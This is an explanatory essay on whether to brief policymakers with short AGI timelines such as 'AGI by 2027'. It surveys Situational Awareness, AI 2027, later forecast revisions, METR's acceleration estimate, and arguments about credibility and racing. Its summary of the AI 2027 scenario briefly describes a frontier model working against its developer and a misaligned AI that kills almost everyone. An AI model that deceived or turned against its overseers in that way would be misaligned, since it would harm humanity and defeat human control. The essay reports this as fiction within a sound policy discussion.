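# Whether to give policymakers short AGI timelines such as "AGI by 2027"

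## What the forecasts said and how they have changed

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though each forecaster defines it slightly differently. Before briefing a government on advanced AI, an adviser has to decide what to say about timing. The adviser can give a flat date, such as "AGI by 2027", or a hedged forecast with a probability and a range, such as a 30% chance by the end of 2027 and even odds by the early 2030s. The adviser can also leave out the date and describe what AI systems already do.

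People who want governments to prepare for AGI disagree about whether to give policymakers short timelines such as "AGI by 2027". Some think officials need to hear the early date while they can still act on it. Others worry that whoever gave the date will lose credibility if AGI doesn't arrive by then. Both sides rely on claims about what the well-known forecasts said, and those claims are often wrong.

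### Where the year 2027 came from

Two documents did the most to link AGI with the year 2027. The first was *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. It extrapolates from the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, when OpenAI's language models went from roughly a preschooler's abilities to those of a smart high-schooler. Aschenbrenner estimated that computing power was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year and algorithmic efficiency by about the same, for a combined factor of ten each year, or ten thousand over four years. He added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", meaning changes that turn a chatbot into an agent that can carry out work. If all three continued, another jump of the same size would arrive by 2027.

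Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He gave no probability, so a reader could take the phrase to mean a one-in-five chance or a better than even one. His milestone was also narrower than "AGI" suggests. In the passage that Axios quoted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), the claim is that models will be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded that claim "open" in mid-2026 because nobody had yet demonstrated autonomous research from start to finish.

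The second document, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story that narrates the next few years month by month, with a fictional company called OpenBrain in the lead. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project to produce it. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text for general readers, summarised the plot in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" takes AI past the human level around the middle of that year and to superintelligence by early 2028. China steals the leading American model, and the two countries race and cut corners on safety. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the developers slow down.

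### The most likely year and the median date

Did the authors expect all this in 2027? Only in one sense of "expect", and an invented example shows which.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, then 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 47% thinly over later years and "never". The modal year, the single most likely one, is 2027. The median date is when the cumulative chance of AGI having arrived reaches 50%. The running totals are 8%, 28%, 43% and 53%, so the median falls in 2029. The forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while also giving a 72% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of it. The median is later than the mode because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but only slightly before it.

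A note added to AI 2027 in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the year its authors considered most likely at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. Readers could have learned about the later medians when the scenario was released. Astral Codex Ten reported then that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 and that the other authors' medians were later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. It told readers to treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one that runs faster than about four in five of the futures the authors had in mind. The title stayed, partly because changing it would have been annoying, and people have argued over it since.

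Articles in the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror, among others, then compared the old modal year with later figures of a different kind, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Comparing a mode of 2027 with a median of 2030 makes the forecast appear to have moved three years later, when the median moved by about two.

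### How the dates moved

The group's milestones change from one update to the next, so the series is easy to misread. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. A company would rather rely on a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is what the group means by AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The August figures below come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and the November figures come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

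| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to January 2025 | AGI | Median 2027 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* appears) | AGI | Median 2028 |
| November 2025 | AGI | "Around 2030, lots of uncertainty" |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | Median about 1.5 years sooner than in January |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median November 2027 |
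| August 2026 | SAR | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely during 2027 (all authors) |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 (all authors) |

The 2025 shift toward later dates looks small compared with earlier changes in forecasts. Kokotajlo's answers on a forecasting site in 2018 implied a median of around 2070, and by the end of 2020 he was saying 2030.

Kokotajlo lengthened his forecast in February 2025 mainly because his colleagues persuaded him that a gap remains between scoring well on benchmarks and doing real research. He lengthened it again that autumn because events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. He shortened it in April 2026 largely because of one measurement, the "time horizon" compiled by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes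 at a given success rate. New models had kept to the faster recent trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. In August the group added two other methods, one based on company revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers, and all three gave similar dates.

These forecasters share a model and a blog but still disagree widely. In August, Eli Lifland, the co-author with the longest timelines, put his median for an Automated Coder at January 2030, with a 10% chance that it comes after October 2070. The 2026 forecasts also depend on assumptions that a listener could easily forget. The August forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, and the November ones assume that nobody deliberately slows down by much.

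The group has also graded its own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July they had revised that to about 75%. Results varied by measure. The scenario predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. At 65% of the predicted pace, the progression from full coding automation to superintelligence, which the scenario places within 2027, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Self-grading deserves some suspicion, but the group published every prediction with its outcome, so anyone can redo the calculation.

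### The estimate behind the November revision

The largest single cause of the jump in November was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks with internal data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

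Doubling the pace of AI progress may require a much larger speedup in researchers' labour, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress in AI comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Because the easy ideas are found first, the labour speedup would now have to be higher still, and Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about ten times.

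Lifland and colleagues translated METR's result into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. Their straight-line projection of the new trend, which assumes no further acceleration, has SAR arriving by the end of 2027. Extrapolating staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028, and the group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's figure, gives February 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was not surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI), he thought the companies had been saying as much for some time.

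The estimate deserves less confidence than the size of the revision suggests. Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. If 1.4 is nearer the truth, AI cannot be contributing a factor of 1.7. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot tell whether the hidden part would settle the matter. METR says much of it had several plausible readings.

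### Where forecasters disagree now

The most detailed reply to the November forecast is Karthik Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, argues that the evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from SAR to TED-AI, because they expect a lack of data in fields outside AI research to stall progress. METR's report doesn't address that doubt. This seems right, and it matters for a briefing because "AGI by 2027" is a claim about TED-AI.

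Tadepalli also doubts that AI labour explains most of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and METR ruled out only growth in *training* compute as the main cause. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic employees put their own speed-up at as much as twelvefold. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI models, a trade few of them would accept. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI asked about giving up frontier models for an older one, GPT-5.2, not about working without AI. Tadepalli accepts that the true figure is higher than 1.3 but thinks it is far below seven.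 Google DeepMind also rejoined the leading companies in the autumn of 2026, which is hard to explain if stronger internal models had kept its rivals ahead.

Larger panels give much later dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median year for superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, is 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% and 25% gives about a 20%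 chance by 2039, though multiplying medians is only a rough method. The AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance before 2028, but for a milestone with no cost limit.

The panel answered six months before METR reported, and its short-range forecasts have not held up well. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared eighteen months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd sat on the same panel and expected faster progress than most of its members, but he forecast a best score of only 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, and the best score was 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous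 open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one such problem in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. He counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, even though it predicted faster progress than occurred.

This is good evidence against treating the panel's dates as the sensible default, but weaker evidence for AGI by 2027, because most of the surprises came on benchmarks and in company revenue. The panel defines AGI in terms of doing people's jobs, and the effects on employment and GDP stayed about as small as most forecasters expected.

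Ege Erdil, an AI researcher with longer timelines, debated Kokotajlo in late November. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosted them for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Erdil still gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that society needs a plan under either estimate.

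## The case for giving policymakers the short forecast

People who want officials to hear an early date rely on four premises:

1. An adviser who expects AGI soon and keeps quiet about it misleads the official.
2. Laws and institutions take years to build, so a forecast helps only if it comes well before the event.
3. Even a modest chance that AGI arrives early can justify acting now.
4. A vivid date wins attention, and the attention leads to useful action.

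The first three claims are mostly sound, but they support a hedged forecast at least as well as an unhedged "AGI by 2027". The case for preferring the unhedged date depends on the claim about attention, which has little evidence behind it.

### What honesty asks for

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called bluntly for candour in MIRI's 2025 piece *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official sounded more worried than the guests, replying that the bigger concern was superintelligence wiping out humanity and that the process could start "in as little as three years".

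One dinner is weak evidence about officials in general, but Soares also reports how people reacted to advance copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not yet do so in public.

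SB 1047 was a California bill that would, more or less, have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to name the threat of extinction openly. Legislators passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. A friend of Soares who helped draft the bill took the veto as proof that this advice was wrong, since a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares drew the opposite lesson. Politicians were attacking AI regulation as a gift to China or to the biggest companies, and he took this as a sign that they hadn't understood that the drafters feared extinction. He concedes that the veto fits both views.

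Soares writes about danger and says little about dates, but his principle also applies to them. Following it means giving a probability, because that is what most forecasters believe. An adviser who sees a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 but tells a minister "AGI by 2027" misleads the minister about as badly as one who says nothing. An adviser whose median forecast is 2045 has the same duty to give a probability.

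Kokotajlo passes this test reasonably well. When a sceptic asked online whether the timeline in *AI 2027* was sincere or the date had been picked to frighten people, he answered that he had believed it was that short. He explained that the draft was finished in December 2024 and that a footnote on the front page disclosed the authors' later medians. A reader who saw only the title would still have misunderstood what they believed.

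A forecaster can be sincere and still benefit from being believed. When Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, the law and security site Lawfare noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. He may only have been backing his beliefs with money, but an official should know about the fund before weighing the forecast.

### How much time a forecast buys

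Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that the world now has to activate a "slow and rickety policy apparatus" to deal with risks that will compound surprisingly quickly. Hardly anyone disputes that policymaking is slow, but its slowness creates an awkward problem for very short forecasts.

If a new regulator takes three years to go from first draft to working staff, and officials begin in January 2027, it will be ready at the end of 2029. *Foundational Beliefs* (2026) uses an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo, which gives a one in four chance that AGI arrives before 2028 and an even chance that it arrives before 2030. By that forecast, the regulator has an even chance of being too late, and Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates. If AGI arrives during 2027, the only useful measures are ones that a government can take within months, such as an executive order or an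 agreement with the companies.

An adviser who mentions only 2027 directs officials to the year in which legislation can do least and leaves out the years from 2030 onward, when a new law could do most. Officials need lead time to legislate, which is an equally good reason to brief them now and to give them the whole range of forecast dates.

### When a modest chance is enough

Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and averts a loss of $100 billion if AGI comes early, but does nothing otherwise. If the chance of an early arrival is *p*, the expected saving is 100*p* billion dollars, which exceeds the cost when *p* is above 10%. The measure has an expected net gain of $15 billion if *p* is 25%, and an expected net loss of $8 billion if *p* is 2%.

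This calculation does not use the median date. In the debate that Patel hosted in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029, though his median was 2040. Kokotajlo, who had shortened his forecast since the one used above, gave more than 50%. If "early" means before 2029, both should buy the measure. Their disagreement would change the decision only for a measure with a threshold between their two figures, such as one that costs 30 to avert the same loss.

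This is the strongest part of the case, but it is easy to overstate because the example assumes that the measure always works. If it works half the time, the threshold doubles to 20%, and if it works one time in five, the threshold is 50%. Measures may well work less often when there is little time to carry them out. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues more generally that anyone deciding when to spend resources should weigh both the probability of each timeline and the impact they could expect to have if it came true. Even if AGI in 2027 is likely, the forecast is of little use to an official who can't do anything by then that would make a difference.

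The example also assumes that the official must decide today. If the same measure will be available next year at the same price and would still take effect in time, waiting is better, because the official will know more by then. Only measures that would take effect too late if delayed have to start now.

The loss of 100 is a guess. If the loss were 10,000, a chance of one in a thousand would be enough to justify acting, so the answer depends largely on the estimate of the loss. A commentary in Lawfare warns against premature action on these grounds and says policymakers are already imposing rules on AI with little empirical basis. It quotes Amodei's criticism of earlier advocates who called for extreme actions "without having the evidence that would justify them". The criticism is fair when an advocate gives a probability without saying how large the loss would be, but it is weaker when the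 proposed measure imposes little burden.

In *What if the timelines are correct?* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calls some actions "no regret" because they are useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2040. His examples include independent testing organisations, better monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, investment in chip manufacturing and electricity, and stronger security at the leading developers. He calls other actions "regretful" if the short timeline turns out to be wrong. For example, a government might require outside testing before any model is released, which adds friction and could provoke a backlash, or developers might adopt security so strict that it makes their employees' work miserable.

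In the example, a measure that costs 10 and returns 12 even if AGI comes in 2040 is worthwhile at any value of *p*, so nobody needs a date to argue for it. The short forecast can change decisions only about the regretful measures. Clark thought those might be necessary, and wrote that the no-regret list would almost certainly be insufficient if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027.

### What advocates said and asked for

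On 17 September 2024, two former OpenAI insiders gave a US Senate subcommittee very different accounts of when AGI might arrive. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's technical staff for three years, called it "plausible" that a company could build AGI "in as little as three years", or by September 2027. He used OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. As evidence, he cited a new OpenAI model that had gone from failing to qualify for an international computer science competition to winning a gold medal, but said significant gaps remained.

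Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board who worked at a Georgetown University research centre, reported in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) that many people inside the leading companies thought AGI achievable within 10 or 20 years, and that some thought it could take as little as one to three. She argued that even if the shortest figure proved wrong, human-level AI within a decade or two was a real enough possibility to require preparation now. She told the senators that she did not know how long they had.

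Saunders asked for legal protection for whistleblowers, third-party testing before and after a model's release, and an independent oversight body. Toner's recommendations overlapped with his, but she also wanted Congress to prepare oversight that it could expand quickly or slowly as AI advanced. She recommended "if-then commitments" too, in which a developer agrees in advance what it will do if a model reaches a given capability. These commitments address the problem of lead time because officials can do the slow work of agreeing on a response without first agreeing on a date.

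A commentary in TIME soon cited the three-year figure as a reason to think that time to act was running out, though it acknowledged that no one knows how much is left.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put much more emphasis on the year. On the day that *AI 2027* appeared, the group published *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025), which describes a path to potential catastrophe "in just two years" and urges policymakers to absorb it. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had founded the Center. But the post later calls for action "whether superintelligent AI systems emerge in one year or ten". It recommends national security audits of the most advanced systems, collecting data from AI companies on cyber incidents, and faster research into how AI models work.

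Apart from compulsory testing and audits, nearly everything these advocates asked for belongs on Clark's no-regret list. They included the early date mainly to get people to listen.

The AI 2027 scenario probably led more people to take short timelines seriously. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that the scenario drew about as much attention as he would have expected in the best tenth of outcomes. He thinks that a concrete story feels more pressing than an abstract argument and that readers are more likely to finish it. He also thinks many people correctly updated toward "it could happen quickly". But the title led people to focus on the exact year more than he and his coauthors had anticipated, and he was disappointed by how little good work others built on the scenario.

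Clark wrote that if timelines are short, one might want to "break through" to policymakers by dramatising specific misuses of AI. He listed this among the regretful options, partly because officials will be harder to alarm next time if the misuse never happens, and partly because talking about a misuse might inspire someone to try it.

### Does attention become policy?

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *Powerless Predictions*, written a month after *AI 2027* appeared, that the landmark forecasts have barely affected policy work, even among the organisations closest to the forecasters. He says that many people make predictions and many lobby, but almost nobody turns the predictions into a political strategy.

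He cites setbacks that followed the policy campaigns of 2023 and 2024 and that he thinks AI safety advocates could have foreseen. As AI became economically valuable, governments' incentives changed, and the international safety summits lost their purpose. Advocates became associated with one American party, and the other party repealed President Biden's executive order on AI. Advocates also wrote rules based on the amount of computing power used in training, a measure that grew steadily less precise. They exaggerated near-term harms and lost credibility.

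Leicht thinks forecasts matter more in AI than in most fields, because policymakers hold few fixed positions on it and chances to act open and close quickly, for example after the first major misuse or the first visible wave of job losses. An organisation that waits for such a chance will lose it to someone better prepared. He therefore wants each organisation to bet on one trajectory. A group that expects job losses to come first should ally with unions, hire accordingly and build a reputation on labour policy years ahead. If the bet fails, the group may become nearly obsolete, but other groups will have made other bets.

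The European think tank CFG recommends the reverse for governments. Its *AI Preparedness* sets out twenty policy options that hold up across five possible futures, from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI improves itself, because a government that bets on one future may be unprepared for another. The two proposals are compatible, since a government's mistake would do more harm than a small advocacy group's.

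Leicht's argument weakens the claim that attention leads to useful action. His bets mostly concern the order of events, such as whether job losses come before catastrophic misuse, and a date alone doesn't help with that. A defender of the short forecast can fairly answer that a month was too soon to judge *AI 2027*, and that a shortage of strategists is no reason to withhold the forecast. Amodei also says policymakers have become more willing to act. But he said this just after describing how Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, had upended cybersecurity, so a demonstrated capability may have persuaded officials where a forecast had not.

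### Does a short date start a race?

Worse, officials might act on the date by trying to reach AGI before China, as Aschenbrenner wanted. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a lead of even a few months in superintelligence could be militarily decisive and that "the United States must win". He says an international safety treaty "seems fanciful" because either side could break out of it too easily. He does want caution, but he expects a large lead to provide the time for it. A country could stop for six months to check that its systems are safe if it were two years ahead, but not if it were only two months ahead.

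*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writing like this helps to create the race it describes. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied how great powers responded to threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons and the ozone hole. Sears found that they tended to fail when they came to see the threat as a matter of national survival. Once a government believes that its survival depends on being first, the reply argues, it will race even without a serious competitor, and a moratorium or a joint international project becomes very hard to propose. The history is suggestive, but it can't easily show which way the causation runs, because states may talk about national survival when they are already rivals.

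*AI 2027* has nearly the opposite moral. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, China has about 10% of the world's computing power and wants an arms control treaty because it fears losing, but its overtures to American diplomats fail. When the American company finds signs that its best model is working against it, its Chinese rival is only two months behind, so a pause could give the rival the lead. In one ending, the Americans keep racing and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. *AI 2027* states that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation".

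Some critics complain that readers took *AI 2027* as a call to compete. The contest with China drives most of the plot, and in both endings the Chinese AI is misaligned, so only an American system can turn out well. The critics' main example is Vice President JD Vance, who was asked shortly after reading *AI 2027* whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then be "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Some of Soares's friends thought this was a bad sign, but Soares was encouraged that Vance was at least engaging with the real problem. Both readings seem possible, and Vance's worry about China doesn't depend on any particular date.

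An adviser can also argue against racing in the same briefing as the forecast. Toner did so in 2024, telling the senators that China was far from overtaking the United States and that well-targeted rules need not slow American companies down. The *AI 2027* group waited until July 2026 to call for a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

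The short date does make that recommendation harder to argue for. If negotiating and verifying a treaty takes five years and AGI is one year away, an official may conclude that racing is the only option. The hedged forecast has a practical advantage here, since an official who hears "perhaps next year, perhaps in the 2030s" still has a reason to start negotiating.

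## The case for hedging the date or leaving it out

If a minister hears "AGI by 2027" and 2028 begins without it, critics of giving an unhedged date expect the minister to remember the year, forget any caveats, and discount the next warning about AI, even if it comes from someone who never mentioned 2027. If they are right, giving an early date risks other people's credibility as well as the forecaster's own.

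There is good evidence that dates slip and caveats vanish. The evidence that the damage spreads to other people is much thinner.

### Dates slip and caveats vanish

Even people who found the November 2026 evidence persuasive think 2027 may pass without AGI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

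Earlier forecasts are also a reason for caution. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an analysis which found, from limited data, that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked. Experts' answers also vary with how the question is framed, and nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median forecast for when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers moved from 2060 to 2047. This history shows that a forecast of any single year can easily change, but it doesn't show that short forecasts are wrong, since the survey median moved to an earlier date.

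Several newspapers ignored the caveat that the *AI 2027* authors' most likely year differed from their medians. In 2026, sympathetic readers were still asking why the report wasn't called "AI 2031". A forecaster may mean a named year as a median, but most listeners will consider the forecast wrong if that year passes without AGI. Short timelines also spread further because they are more surprising, and outsiders can easily mistake them for the middle of expert opinion.

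Policymakers may still misread a date that comes with a probability. One sceptic of *AI 2027* argued that most people can't think sensibly about a 10% chance of disaster and instead round it to "it won't happen" or "it's guaranteed". Officials have analysts who can do better, but a minister may hear only the analyst's one-line summary.

### What a miss costs

Consider a listener who is split evenly between trusting a forecaster and trusting a sceptic who puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 3%. The forecaster says 30%, and the listener hears 30%. If AGI doesn't arrive, the forecaster had given that outcome a 70% chance and the sceptic had given it 97%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the listener's new trust in the forecaster:

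(0.5 × 0.70) ÷ (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.97) = 0.35 ÷ 0.835 ≈ 42%

Now suppose the listener heard "AGI by 2027" as a 90% chance. The forecaster had then given the actual outcome only 10%, and trust falls much further:

(0.5 × 0.10) ÷ (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.97) = 0.05 ÷ 0.535 ≈ 9%

If AGI does arrive, the same formula applies with the probabilities of a hit. Trust rises to 91% (0.15 ÷ 0.165) for the forecast heard as 30% and to 97% (0.45 ÷ 0.465) for the one heard as 90%.

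| Forecast as heard | Trust after a miss | Trust after a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 91% |
| 90% | 9% | 97% |

A forecaster who sounds more certain gains 6 points of trust if the prediction comes true and loses 33 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 30%, the forecaster's trust will average 57% if the audience hears the forecast as 30%, and 36% if they hear it as nearly certain. Giving the date without a hedge does better on average only if the true chance is above about 85%, far more than even Kokotajlo's group gives for AGI by the end of 2027.

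The example favors hedging in one respect, because it covers only one forecast. If a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance in each of three successive years and it never arrives, trust in the forecaster falls to about 27%. Real listeners also see other evidence. If AI visibly transforms several industries in 2027 without reaching AGI, a reasonable official might trust the forecaster more.

### Does the damage spread?

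The worry that one group's missed date will discredit others is older than *AI 2027*. In 2023, when leading scientists and company heads were signing statements about extinction, someone in the field imagined how 2028 might look if AGI were still a decade or more away. The alarm would seem a bit silly, as *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report that warned of economic collapse, now does to many people. Politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed, and the world might be just entering the most dangerous period, when advocates would need them most.

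Others replied that AI would be so impressive by then that nobody would call the warnings a false alarm. After the progress of 2026, that reply looks strong as a defence of people who said AI would advance quickly, but weaker for those who said it would be dangerous. If people benefit from ever better systems for years and see no catastrophe, they may conclude that the pessimists were wrong about the threat, even though they were right about the technology.

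*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post from mid-2025, shows how the damage from a missed date might spread. It proposes that if the world in January 2028 feels much as it did in 2025, people worried about AI should pause and reconsider their focus on doom. Although the post describes AI risk as a real concern, it compares the mood to earlier fears about unbreathable air, overpopulation and the year 2000, and suggests that some of the dread may have psychological roots. One reply objected that most people with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so a 2028 test would make no sense on about 80% of recorded predictions. The objection is correct, but if a sympathetic insider would judge a whole community by its most famous date, a busy legislator could easily do the same.

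A commenter in *conversation among cade metz michael vassar jessica taylor*, an online discussion, wished that someone prominent would publicly combine long timelines with strong warnings about superintelligence. That way, someone would still have credibility if current language models turned out not to lead to superintelligence. But the commenter doubted that credibility works this way, since it doesn't seem to in many other areas. The doubt is fair, because politicians often keep listening to economists and intelligence agencies after bad forecasts, though those institutions have a standing that AI safety groups lack.

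### The dispute over the title

Yudkowsky, who shares the fears of the *AI 2027* authors, made the best-known complaint about its title. In the argument over forecasts that followed his *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he described the title as "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". He thought the authors had made short-term gains to the detriment of more cooperative people. He hadn't objected earlier because he didn't expect an objection to have any effect.

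Kokotajlo was fairly confident that an objection from Yudkowsky would have made a difference. His team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and wasn't set on the title. Yudkowsky accepted that his silence might have been an error. Kokotajlo then looked up the team's vote on names. His first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like", followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". In hindsight he thought only the last would have been better, and even that option came with a web address containing 2027.

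One co-author has defended the choice of 2027. The co-author thinks it is fair to set a story in the most likely year if that year falls roughly between the forecaster's 15th and 85th percentiles and the forecaster is open about it. The co-author also says that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and that the team did not explicitly choose it to help the story spread. A supporter compared the scenario to a project plan whose steps add up to four months even though the planner expects the job to take six, because the other two months are for delays that nobody can specify in advance.

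The comparison explains the choice well, but it supports the critics' point, because a manager who reads "four months" on the cover will expect the work in four months.

A better defence of the title "AI 2027" is that a later year would have made little difference. If AI is plainly no ordinary technology by the end of 2027, few people will hold the title against its authors, and if it still looks ordinary, "AI 2029" would have fared no better. This seems right about both extremes, but it leaves out the case in between, where AI is advancing very fast without having reached AGI and opponents of regulation want an easy reason to dismiss its supporters. A title without a year would not have given them that reason, though it might also have attracted fewer readers.

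### Have advocates already cried wolf?

Some people think AI safety advocates have already lost credibility. In late 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said the advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world.

A writer sympathetic to the advocates looked for the failed predictions they were accused of making. The accusers cited none, and often treated a call for regulation as a forecast of disaster. The writer then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of catastrophe that had proved false, and received none that qualified. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a frequent target of the accusation, had said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans might be 5 to 20 years away, so nobody can call him wrong before 2043.

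The search did turn up some bad judgment. In 2023 the non-profit Future Society proposed strict rules for models trained with as few as 10^23 operations, arguing that they could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above that threshold, without disaster. Hostile listeners will sometimes treat a proposed precaution like this as a prediction of catastrophe, even though it isn't one.

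This only partly clears the advocates. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the appeal, many of them on the writer's side of the debate. The search also took place a few months before *AI 2027* gave critics the memorable date they had lacked. The writer concluded that the charge was weak so far but would become fair if AI capable of disempowering humanity did not arrive within ten years. The writer also advised forecasters to emphasise their uncertainty.

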